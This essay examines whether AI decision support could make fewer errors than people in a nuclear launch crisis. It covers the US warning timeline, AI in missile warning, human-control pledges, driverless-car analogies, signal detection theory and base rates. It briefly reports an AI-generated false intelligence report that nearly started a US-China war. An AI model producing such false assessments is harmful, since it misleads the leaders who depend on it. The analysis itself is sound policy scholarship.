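# Can AI decision support be more reliable than people in a nuclear crisis, and how could anyone tell?

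## How a nuclear warning becomes a decision, and where AI could help

AI decision support in a nuclear crisis means software that assesses warnings of attack, summarises intelligence or recommends options, while a person makes the decision. It attracts interest largely because time is short. A missile from Russia would reach the United States in about half an hour, and American procedure leaves the president only a few of those minutes to decide whether to fire back. The people who assess the warning can raise a false alarm (judging that an attack is under way when it is not) or make a miss (failing to recognise a real attack). Some analysts argue that AI only has to make fewer of these mistakes than tired and frightened people do. That claim is hard to test because error rates are hard to establish for a decision that no leader has faced since 1945.

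### From the first detection to the order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures a country uses to warn and give orders to its nuclear forces. Most of what outsiders know about NC3 concerns the American version. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, it has an estimated 250 ground, space and airborne systems, which are projected to cost $154 billion to sustain and modernise from 2025 to 2034.

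The most detailed public timetable is unofficial. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the sequence for an attack by Russian land-based missiles. Bruce Blair was a Minuteman missile launch officer who later became a persistent critic of the arrangements he describes.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | US infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust plume and send the data to warning centres |
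| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9 to 10 | An officer briefs the president on the threat, the options and their consequences |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the teams confirm the attack |
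| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates, deliberates and may consult others |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon war room writes and transmits the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order and prepare their weapons |
| 22 to 27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on US territory |

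The infrared satellites and the radars work on different physical principles by design. Under a US doctrine called "dual phenomenology", officers look for two independent sources of evidence, such as heat and radar reflections, before they tell the president that an attack is under way. Something that fools one kind of sensor is unlikely to fool the other at the same moment. In the 1983 false alarm that made the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov famous, sunlight on clouds misled an infrared satellite system, but sunlight does not produce a radar echo. On Blair's figures, however, the radars provide no evidence until minute 10 at the earliest, by which time the president has already heard the briefing. If they detect the missiles only at minute 15, the president has two minutes left to deliberate.

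Sensor warnings go through a conference call before they can reach the president. Records at the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government documents, describe a Cold War procedure called the Missile Attack Conference. The commander of the North American air defence command (NORAD) would start the conference, and the most senior participant then decided whether the matter needed the president. Most alerts never got that far. One declassified report in the archive describes two missiles that the Soviet Union launched from the Kurile Islands one March evening. The launches were not unusual, but the projected "fan" of impact points for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a threat assessment conference and closed it five minutes later, after establishing that both missiles had landed in Kamchatka.

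If the call reaches the president, the president alone decides. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may take advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. A military aide carries a satchel that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can pick one of these or, if there is time, ask Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, to draw up another. Senior advisers join the call if they can be reached, and according to Blair they listen in silence unless the president asks for their views.

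Even the identity of the main adviser is uncertain. In Blair's 2019 timetable, the head of Strategic Command briefs the president and makes a recommendation. In a version he published three months later, the briefer is the duty officer at the Pentagon's command centre, a one-star general or a colonel. Anyone comparing AI advice with human advice would need to know which officer to measure, because a four-star commander and a colonel on a night shift may not perform alike.

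### Why launch on warning leaves so few minutes

Launch on warning means ordering a nuclear strike after an attack is detected and before its warheads land. It is appealing because missiles in fixed silos, and much of the command system, might not survive the attack. It became feasible in the early 1970s, when the United States began deploying satellites that could detect a launch within a minute.

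The deadline comes from working backwards through the table. Warheads begin to land at about minute 27. The silo missiles take five minutes to launch, so the first has to leave by minute 22. Before that, crews need two minutes, the war room needs two to send the order, and the president needs most of a minute to give it, so deliberation has to end at minute 17. Detection, assessment, assembling the conference and the briefing use up the first ten minutes, which leaves seven for deliberation. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, puts the president's share at roughly six, as Ronald Reagan did, and the Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten. Missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, less time than the whole procedure takes, and stealthy cruise missiles might give no warning.

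No rule obliges a president to act this fast. Defenders of the present posture, as the Council on Foreign Relations summarises them, point out that some US forces would survive a first strike and that a president may wait. They add that having both a prompt and a delayed option strengthens deterrence, and that no president would be likely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. The disagreement is old. According to a National Security Archive history (2019), the physicist Richard Garwin thought launch on warning could strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a Reagan administration official, attacked it in the *Washington Post*. Blair replies to the defenders by describing how the procedure works in practice. People who play the president in exercises complain that it "jams" them into deciding too early, and General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said that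 its builders had biased it towards launching before the first warhead arrived. This evidence is testimony rather than measurement, but it comes from people who had run the procedure.

Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council, suggests in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that faster detection and analysis might give a president longer to think, and that even a few minutes would matter. Blair's timetable suggests the gain would be modest. Satellites already report within a minute, and software cannot make ground radars detect a missile before it climbs above their horizon. Most of the five minutes from minute 4 to minute 9 is spent getting people to the telephone. That leaves the three-minute initial assessment and the one-minute briefing for AI to shorten. If AI helps in this scenario, it will probably do so more by making the assessment more accurate than by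 making it quicker. AI could also reduce the time available. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, warned in a speech reported in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* (2026) that adversaries may use it to speed up targeting and cyberattacks in ways that shorten decisions and raise the risk of escalation.

In a nuclear crisis that grows out of a slowly escalating war, leaders might instead have days or weeks to decide, and AI advice could then cover far more than a missile's track.

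### Four tasks for AI, and whether anyone can mark the answers

The narrowest job for AI is to classify a signal, for example by judging whether a hot spot is a missile and where it is heading. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to cut the number of false missile tracks reaching the US Space Force. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. Other programs could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or pick out sensor readings that point to broken equipment. Classification has a right answer that is soon known, as it was in Kamchatka. Countries test missiles and launch rockets often enough to supply real cases. None of those cases is a nuclear attack, however, so engineers can count false alarms on live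 data but can look for missed attacks only in simulations. The president also needs to know whether a launch is a threat, and Agahi notes that judging this takes political and military context that an AI system may lack.

Fusing intelligence means combining satellite, radar and other reports into a single picture. Analysts can often check parts of that picture afterwards, such as whether two radar returns came from one object or which unit fired a missile. The broader judgement that a country is getting ready to strike is much harder to check, because forces go on alert and stand down again, and outsiders may never learn whether they would have fired.

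Predicting an adversary has the same weakness in a stronger form. According to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, software from the company Rhombus, which holds a $200 million US Air Force contract, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate. It is difficult to judge that rate without knowing how hard the questions were. Someone who predicts every morning that a given country will not test a missile that day will be right on most days. A useful comparison would need human analysts' scores on the same questions. Predictions are also hard to check once leaders act on them, because if a predicted attack never comes, either the action deterred it or the prediction was wrong. Rhombus says that its software once helped to calm India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases which observers could have mistaken for nuclear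 escalation. Supporters hope for this kind of help, but the account is the company's own.

The last task is to recommend a response. Vaddi imagines software that tells a president which targets matter little for the political aim, or which ones earlier strikes have probably destroyed. Whether a target has been destroyed is a question of fact, but whether to retaliate, and how heavily, depends on what the president values, and nobody can see what the options not chosen would have led to. Blair recounts an exercise in which President Jimmy Carter, according to a general who stood next to him, reacted angrily to a limited Soviet strike and ordered a massive counterattack. Blair thinks the order was disproportionate, and many readers will agree, but there is no established correct answer to compare it with.

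Evidence about reliability is therefore easiest to collect for the first steps in the sequence and scarcest for the president's decision. A good score for sorting missile tracks does not show that an AI system would give reliable advice about retaliation.

### AI in and near NC3 in 2026

How much AI the American NC3 system already contains depends partly on what counts as part of it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. A month after his article appeared, the contractor SciTec (2025) announced that the Space Force had accepted its new missile-warning software for operational use at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. The software, part of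 the FORGE programme, processes data from the infrared warning satellites, and a SciTec director said that it had "AI/ML throughout the stack". The Congressional Research Service counts those satellites and their ground systems as part of NC3, and by that definition the American system already uses machine learning.

SciTec has a commercial reason to advertise AI. Space Operations Command (2025) and Space Systems Command announced the same delivery and promised better accuracy and faster warning, but didn't mention AI. It seems likely that the system uses some machine learning, probably for image processing and signal detection, which are very different tasks from advising a president. None of the three announcements gives a false-alarm rate or a miss rate. SciTec's main claim is greater sensitivity, which lets operators detect fainter threats sooner, but a more sensitive detector can also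 produce more false alarms.

The Pentagon wants to go further. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, published *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), a request for AI software to combine video, satellite imagery, radar and classified reports into a running picture of space and missile threats. Results must appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Each alert must carry a confidence score, and the output should suit both fully automated workflows and those with an analyst in the loop. Bidders have to show gains in speed and accuracy over "existing baseline systems", according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). Those systems are older software, so a product could pass without anyone having compared it with a human analyst. The request covers missile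 threats in general, and the unit has not said whether the result will feed nuclear warning.

Nuclear uses of AI do not seem to be the Pentagon's priority. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) that these uses rank below planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though the department is bringing AI into the cybersecurity of NC3. Correll named AI among the things the Pentagon is integrating as it modernises its nuclear forces, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*.

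Shanahan worries more about AI influencing decisions indirectly, through intelligence and surveillance systems outside NC3. These systems shape what leaders see, and leaders may not know that AI was involved. For example, a 2026 War on the Rocks article on US-Chinese AI talks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the two countries that spring, during the American campaign against Iran.

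Much of the information needed to compare the reliability of AI and people remains secret. Outsiders do not know which models the warning centres use, what data they were tested on, how often they err, or how confident a program must be before an officer receives an alert. They know even less about Russian and Chinese systems.

### What the promises of human control cover

Governments have said more about who will decide. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use, meaning that a person must approve each action before it happens. Britain and France adopted versions of the pledge. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which China had never said before, as KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step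 to limit AI* (2024) reported. Their statement is narrower than the American pledge because it leaves out the information behind the decision. Congress stated as policy in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's order requires positive human action. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents, with no way to verify or enforce the agreement. After they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the vaguer Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

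These commitments concern who has the authority to use nuclear weapons, so an officer could pass on a mistaken AI assessment, and a president could act on it, without breaking any of them. Their drafters also did not mean to keep AI out of the warning system. Chris McGuire, who proposed the American pledge while working at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk that people misstate it as "no AI in NC3". He expects AI to be hugely beneficial to early warning and wants only the decision to use the weapons kept for the president. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) notes that this division leaves it unclear what human control means when the person in control relies on assessments that AI produced, or has too little time to do otherwise.

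## The argument that AI only has to be better than people

Supporters of AI decision support can admit that its advice will sometimes be wrong, since human advice is sometimes wrong too. What matters to them is which is wrong more often. The argument runs as follows:

1. People who assess warnings and choose responses in a nuclear crisis make mistakes, because they are frightened, tired and short of time.
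2. An AI system would make fewer mistakes at the same task.
3. Fewer mistakes mean less expected harm (the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up).
4. A government should therefore use the system, even if it is only slightly better than people.

Writers on nuclear weapons rarely spell out all four steps. The full argument is easier to find in older debates about driverless cars and military robots.

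### Cars that are slightly safer than drivers

*With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), from the American research institute RAND, is an early and clear statement of the argument. RAND thought it sensible to allow driverless cars on the roads once regulators judged them safer than the average human driver. Crashes were killing about 30,000 people a year in the United States, mostly because of human error, and waiting for perfect cars would leave people driving in the meantime.

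In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how many lives would be lost by waiting for self-driving cars to become almost perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios. In one, cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020 and save about 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives. Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios, and early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every one.

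Very little of this benefit comes from the initial 10 per cent improvement in safety. The cars improve as they cover more miles, and in the early scenario they are about 90 per cent safer than today's drivers by 2035. An AI system that advises on nuclear attacks would get no such practice, so it is much harder to justify accepting a small improvement now by arguing that a large one will follow.

Kalra thought the right threshold for allowing self-driving cars probably lay somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. She thought a bad crash might provoke a backlash that stopped the whole industry. She also pointed out that there was no accepted method for showing that a car was safer than a human driver before it went into wide use.

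### Robots that might behave better than soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made a similar case for autonomous weapons since the late 2000s. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argued that robots that behaved better than soldiers, "even if still imperfect", would reduce civilian casualties. Much of the article documents human failings. It cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour.

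Arkin argues that robots would feel neither anger nor fear, and that they could hold their fire when unsure of a target because they would not need to protect themselves. He says they could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He cites this as a probable factor in the USS *Vincennes*'s shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. The *Vincennes* case is the closest of his examples to nuclear warning, where officers also have to interpret ambiguous signals quickly.

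Arkin had survey data about soldiers but only expectations about robots. He listed telling combatants from civilians among the problems engineers still had to solve. In IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he suggested there might even be a moral imperative to use robots that did better than people, but he wanted proof first. In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) called for a moratorium until such weapons could outperform soldiers at avoiding civilian casualties, and accepted a ban if they never could. The nuclear versions of the argument rarely include such a test.

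Many critics of autonomous weapons object that machines lack human understanding and compassion. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges these objections. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, concedes that the case for letting machines choose targets is stronger than critics have allowed, at least in restricted settings. He still thinks letting them choose is wrong, for reasons that do not depend on the results, so even a very low error rate would not answer his objection. The objection has less force against AI that only advises, since a person would still choose the target.

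### The nuclear versions

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who have both taught nuclear strategy to US Air Force personnel, proposed an AI system that would detect an attack, pick a response the president had approved in advance, and order it. They worried most that hypersonic and stealthy missiles were shrinking the time a president has to respond. They liked AI's ability to weigh options in a "thoroughly unemotional manner", but they called its failures "numerous" and noted that a computer cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as it can learn the board game Go. They based their case on speed and deterrence, and hardly at all on error rates. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) disputed the claim about speed. He argued that Russia's new glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long distance, so it would give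 leaders more warning.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin's 2024 sequel in War on the Rocks, comes closer to the argument about mistakes. After the election, a new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. If an attack came, the software would find the most similar scenario and show the president the response chosen for it. This might help the president avoid "the bad decision-making that often accompanies high-stress situations". Lowther and McGiffin call this manual mode. The system would also have an automatic mode, in which it would authorise the matching response itself.

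Only manual mode is decision support, because the president can reject the suggestion. In automatic mode, a false alarm could lead straight to a launch, since nobody would have to confirm that the attack was real. Lowther and McGiffin defend automatic mode as a deterrent, arguing that an enemy who is certain of retaliation should hold back. They may be right, but a system can deter an enemy without making fewer mistakes. The main benefit of manual mode comes from thinking calmly in advance, and a president could get much of that benefit without AI by rehearsing with advisers and writing the choices down.

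Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, would take a Waymo driverless taxi over an ordinary human driver "10 times out of 10", even if the taxi makes some mistakes that a person wouldn't. He expects AI to do much intelligence and targeting work better than a "sleep-deprived 25-year-old" within five or ten years, though he said that in 2026 it could not yet do so. However, Waymo's crash record can be compared with that of human drivers, and there is no such record for nuclear advice.

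In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) proposes an AI adviser that counsels restraint. He distinguishes the stress of having too much information and too little time, which warning computers already relieve, from the fear of starting a nuclear war by mistake. To address that fear, he wants software that looks for evidence that an alert is false and shows it to people who might otherwise be too frightened to consider it. Developers would train the software on past false alarms.

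A mistake by Sankaran's adviser might do less damage than a mistake by software that recommends launching. If the adviser wrongly persuaded a president to wait, the United States could still retaliate with its submarines, whereas nobody can call back a missile. But developers could not train the adviser on false alarms alone, because it could then get a perfect score by calling every alert false. They would also need examples of real attacks, which they would have to simulate.

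### Human mistakes and human disobedience

Critics of nuclear AI rarely deny that people make bad decisions under stress. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Singer (2026) considers it very unlikely that leaders will hand nuclear decisions to machines. But Singer thinks that missiles that manoeuvre around sensors will leave leaders less time to decide, and that people decide worse when hurried. Leaders tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous options US officials considered in the Cuban Missile Crisis came from its frantic early days, and the officials had time to discard them.

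People can also fail because they have too much to read. In 1962, as O'Brien recounts, American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base where the Soviet Union stored nuclear warheads, and later photographs of it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the two sets until January 1963, after the crisis. During the crisis, American commanders were planning to bomb and invade the island. Software that matched the photographs could have been extremely valuable, even if it recommended nothing. O'Brien strongly opposes automated launch but supports this kind of use.

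In "Salvific User Error" (*Survival*, 2026), the political scientist Nathan Orlando argues that people have prevented nuclear war by departing from their instructions, and that the doubt, fear and caution that make people imperfect also make deterrence safer. According to a detailed summary by the broadcaster RTVI, one of his examples is Petrov, who had orders to report the apparent missile launches up the chain of command. Petrov judged the alarm to be false, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles.

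Now that Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles is well known, designers could build it into a program. It would be harder to build in the next good reason for disbelieving an alarm, because nobody has thought of it yet. Petrov is famous because he was right, but people can also depart from instructions in dangerous ways, and anyone who wants to know whether disobedience helps on balance would have to count both kinds of case. Finally, decision support keeps a human officer in Petrov's role, so Orlando's argument works against it only if an AI assessment would make officers less willing to act on their own doubts.

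A better objection to the claim about human error is that it often describes one exhausted officer, who may be the wrong comparison. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that nuclear states have built their systems so that safety no longer depends on one person refusing to turn a key. If so, the human baseline (the measured performance of people on the same task) should come from whole teams with their procedures and two kinds of sensor, and these teams are harder to outperform than one officer. The president is an exception because the president decides alone.

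### Whether AI would do better at the same task

In January 2025 Paul Scharre argued against nuclear AI in a public debate in Washington. "AI systems are terrible at adapting to novelty," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, so one would expect them to fail catastrophically in a nuclear crisis. There has been no nuclear war to supply training data. Orlando made a similar claim in 2026, citing the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to keep out bots and ChatGPT-4's inability to explain its own thinking.

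These statements are out of date as general claims about AI. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and programs had learned to solve many CAPTCHAs before Orlando's article appeared. By late 2026 leading models were solving research problems in mathematics that no person had solved, so they can do more than repeat their training data. This doesn't show that they would cope with a nuclear crisis, because a mathematical problem stays the same while the model works on it and nobody is trying to disguise it.

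O'Brien points out that an adversary may flood sensors with misleading data before a war and attack satellites and communication links once it starts. A Go program, by contrast, always has the exact position of every piece. Singer notes that making AI resistant to manipulated inputs has proved very difficult. But O'Brien admits that people would struggle in these conditions as well, and he offers no measurements of how well either would perform. His argument gives a reason to doubt that AI would do better than people, but it doesn't show that AI would do worse.

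Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, describes a false alarm in November 1979, when somebody loaded a training tape into a live US warning computer by mistake. A realistic tape contains the data that a real attack would produce, so an AI system that judged only by sensor data would almost certainly have treated it as a real attack. Someone had to look beyond that data to recognise the mistake. Designers could give the software other information, such as a schedule of exercises or a separate connection to each radar station, but only if they foresaw the problem.

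Scharre also worried that a system might be accurate for years in peacetime and then fail in a crisis, after officers had learned to trust it. "The same task" therefore has to mean the task under crisis conditions. His 2025 remark about data still applies here. Developers might be able to build a good adviser without examples of nuclear war, but they would find it very hard to show that it was good.

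Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who took the other side in the debate, replied that AI could handle the calculations and leave the judgement to people, who would have more time for it. Her reply is stronger for tracking missiles, where developers can check the answers, than for working out what an enemy intends.

### Why fewer mistakes might not mean less harm

For false alarms, the expected harm per year is roughly the product of four quantities:

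*alerts per year × chance that the assessment is wrong × chance that a wrong assessment leads to a launch × harm from that launch*

A more accurate AI system reduces the second quantity, but using it may change the others. Suppose the system makes 10 per cent fewer mistakes, but officers check its assessments less carefully than they would check a colleague's. If each mistake then becomes twice as likely to lead to a launch, expected harm rises by 80 per cent (0.9 × 2 = 1.8). Even an increase of just over 11 per cent in the chance that a mistake leads to a launch would cancel the benefit.

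Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, allows that better AI may make some systems safer but may elsewhere cause overconfidence that makes nuclear accidents more likely. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) credits AI with improving strategic warning but cautions that it creates new vulnerabilities that could lead to inadvertent escalation. Both describe what could happen without estimating how large the effects would be. These risks might not matter much if AI greatly reduced mistakes, but they could outweigh the benefit of a system that is only slightly better than people.

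Lin argues that nobody can assess the risk of AI in nuclear command separately from the forces under that command. A country with no silo missiles would have less need to launch on warning, so a false alarm would be less dangerous whether a person or an AI raised it. By the same reasoning, an AI adviser that was slightly better than people might still be a worse choice than some other reform. O'Brien, for instance, would restore in-flight refuelling to the president's aircraft, which could give a president extra hours to decide from a fairly safe place. Governments could also do this and adopt AI.

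Lin judges nuclear uses of AI by several conditions rather than a single comparison of error rates. He considers a use less risky if mistakes would have minor consequences, if companies already use something similar, if people have time to review the output, and if there is a clear right answer to check it against. It also helps if the rest of the system can work without the AI, and if there is some way to contain the worst failures. Lin does not combine these conditions into a score, but he thinks a use makes more sense the more of them it meets. Software that predicts when missile parts will need replacing does well, while software that recommends a response to an incoming attack does badly, because the stakes are enormous, there is almost no time for review, and there is often no agreed right answer. A small advantage over people would not be enough to justify such software by these criteria.

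### Launch as a political judgement

Vaddi told ChinaTalk that Schneider was "probably right" about AI doing intelligence and targeting work better than people, but objected that using nuclear weapons is "inherently a political decision". A president has to consider whether the enemy's people will fight on, how other countries will react and what will happen in domestic politics, and also draws on personal experience and feelings. Schneider gave an example from the American strikes on Iran. A computer might predict with 97 per cent certainty that a bomb would kill the country's supreme leader, but it could not predict with much confidence who would succeed him or whether there would be unrest.

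Part of this is a claim about AI's ability, which may stop being true. Vaddi himself accepts that AI might become quite good at analysing how people will behave. The deeper problem is that the choice also depends on what a president values. If two presidents choose differently only because their values differ, neither has made a mistake, so it makes no sense to say that AI would make fewer mistakes.

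This narrows the argument for AI advice but doesn't defeat it. Whether missiles are on their way is a question of fact, and a president who believes a false alarm will make a political judgement about an attack that isn't happening. McGuire's objection is even narrower, because he argues against automatic response but favours AI in early warning. He told ChinaTalk that keeping the initial decision with the president has little downside apart from "a very stressful few minutes", while removing people entirely would add substantial risk for minimal benefit.

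Even so, it may be hard to separate the facts from the judgement if, as Lin imagines, an automated chain supplies everything the leader knows. Singer doubts that leaders would blindly follow an AI system's advice against their own judgement, because politicians are confident in themselves. That is plausible when the advice is about what to do, but even a confident politician has no independent way to check a report from such a chain that 200 missiles are approaching.

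### Better than people, or below a fixed limit

Scharre's most sweeping objection is that nuclear command requires "zero tolerance for failures". He argued that society may tolerate some errors from driverless cars, and perhaps even from conventional airstrikes, but cannot tolerate any in nuclear command. Taken literally, this standard would also disqualify people, since human operators have raised false alarms too. Rejecting an AI system because it is imperfect could leave the job to a less reliable group of people. The standard is more workable if "zero" means a very low limit on failures.

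An AI system could be held to a relative standard or an absolute one. The relative standard requires it to make fewer mistakes than people. The absolute standard requires the risk to be below a fixed level, whether people or machines do the work.

A system can easily meet the relative standard of doing better than people and still fail an absolute limit on risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a mistaken launch is now 1 in 1,000 a year and that AI advice cuts it by 10 per cent, to 9 in 10,000. That is an improvement on people alone, but if the limit is 1 in 10 million a year, as some analysts have proposed, the risk is still 9,000 times too high. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would fall from about 4.9 per cent to 4.4 per cent. That reduction is a large benefit, given how many people could die, but few would knowingly accept the remaining risk.

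Conversely, a system could meet the limit while making a mistaken launch five times as likely, if the annual risk were 1 in 100 million without AI and 1 in 20 million with it.

The right standard depends on what else a government is willing to change. If it will keep the option of launching on warning regardless, the choice is between people with AI and people without it, so the relative standard is the right one. If it is willing to change its forces or procedures, and people with AI fail the absolute standard, that is a reason to make those changes, but not to go back to unaided people, who in the first example fail by an even wider margin.

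The relative standard suits cars better than nuclear weapons partly because crashes are frequent and each does limited harm. If regulators approve a car that turns out to be worse than human drivers, they will soon see this in the crash statistics and can withdraw the car. If a government makes the same error with an AI adviser for nuclear crises, it might not find out until there has been a mistaken launch.

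Both standards are hard to apply. To use the relative standard, a government needs to know how often people make mistakes as well as how often AI does. The absolute standard doesn't require a comparison with people, but its limit is so low that experience can hardly show whether a system meets it. Even if the risk of a mistaken launch were as high as 1 in 1,000 a year, there would be a 92 per cent chance of going 80 years without one.

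## What counts as an error: false alarms, misses and rare attacks

An adviser can misjudge a warning by raising a false alarm or by missing an attack, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Anyone judging whether people or AI err less has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Signal detection theory is the standard way to describe this trade-off. It grew out of military research on spotting aircraft with radar, and medical researchers now use it to assess diagnoses. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, proposed using it to score intelligence analysts. Every judgement has one of four outcomes:

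| | Attack under way | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessor raises the alarm** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Assessor stays quiet** | Miss | Correct silence |

The hit rate is the share of real attacks that the assessor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events it flags. Both depend on the decision threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before the assessor raises the alarm. A low threshold catches nearly every attack but produces many false alarms, and a high one does the reverse.

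Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a curve, known as the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Changing the threshold only moves an assessor along the curve. To raise the whole curve, the assessor needs better evidence or has to make better use of it. A common measure of the curve's height is d′ ("d-prime"):

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

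Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero, however often they raise the alarm.

McClelland illustrates a shift in the threshold for firing with two disasters in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 the crew of the USS *Stark* tracked an Iraqi jet and judged that it wasn't hostile, but its missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. McClelland thinks the first disaster probably made captains in the Gulf more willing to fire. That is conjecture, though experiments do show that people move their thresholds when the consequences of misses and false alarms change. If McClelland is right, software might have helped less than Arkin suggests, because the people choosing its threshold would have remembered the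 *Stark* too.

American missile warning already uses more than one threshold. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes partly redacted Strategic Command rules from 2011, which newer rules may have replaced. For short-range missiles aimed at forces overseas, commanders want the fastest possible warning and accept more false reports. For an attack on the United States, the rules require "unambiguous" warning, even though some of the same satellites supply the data for both. According to the rules, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never reduce it to zero. Hayes thinks it is misleading, perhaps delusional, to plan on having unambiguous information.

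Under the rules, a report is false if it fails the criteria for release or describes an event that did not happen. Failing to report a launch that meets the criteria is a "mission failure". By these definitions, an operator who correctly reports a Russian missile test has made no error, even if somebody further up the chain mistakes the test for an attack. An AI system could therefore have an excellent record of reporting launches even if nobody has measured how well it recognises attacks.

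### Always and never

Nuclear forces as a whole face a similar trade-off, which the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the always/never dilemma. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) told the US Senate that deterrence requires high assurance that the country can always strike, even after a devastating attack. The country also needs high assurance that nobody will ever use a nuclear weapon by accident or without authority. Steps towards one goal can undermine the other. If junior commanders may fire on their own authority, an enemy gains less by killing the president, but a confused commander is more likely to start a war. Feaver concluded that there is "no single optimal solution" and that the right balance changes with technology and world politics.

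The parallel with false alarms and misses is not exact, because a president who launches on a false alarm has the legal authority to do so, and the weapons would be working as ordered. But warning procedures can also tilt towards "always". McDonnell (2018), in *Prove It*, warned that training crews to respond promptly to a surprise attack could have this effect.

Feaver adds that earlier leaders sometimes found ways to improve the system without making the dilemma worse. In signal detection terms, they raised the curve. An AI adviser that gives fewer false alarms than people may not be this kind of improvement, because it may just have a higher threshold and miss more attacks.

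### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose that 1 in every 100,000 events that warning staff assess is a real attack. This proportion is the base rate. Suppose also that the assessor, whether a person or a program, flags 99 per cent of attacks and only 0.1 per cent of harmless events. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged event is an attack:

*hit rate × base rate ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))*

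Out of 100,000 events, the assessor almost certainly flags the one attack, but it also flags about 100 harmless events. A flag is therefore right only about 1 per cent of the time. Halving the false alarms would raise this to about 2 per cent, while catching every attack would barely change it. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1 in 100,000 for a flag to be right half the time, and to 1 in 10 million for it to be right 99 per cent of the time.

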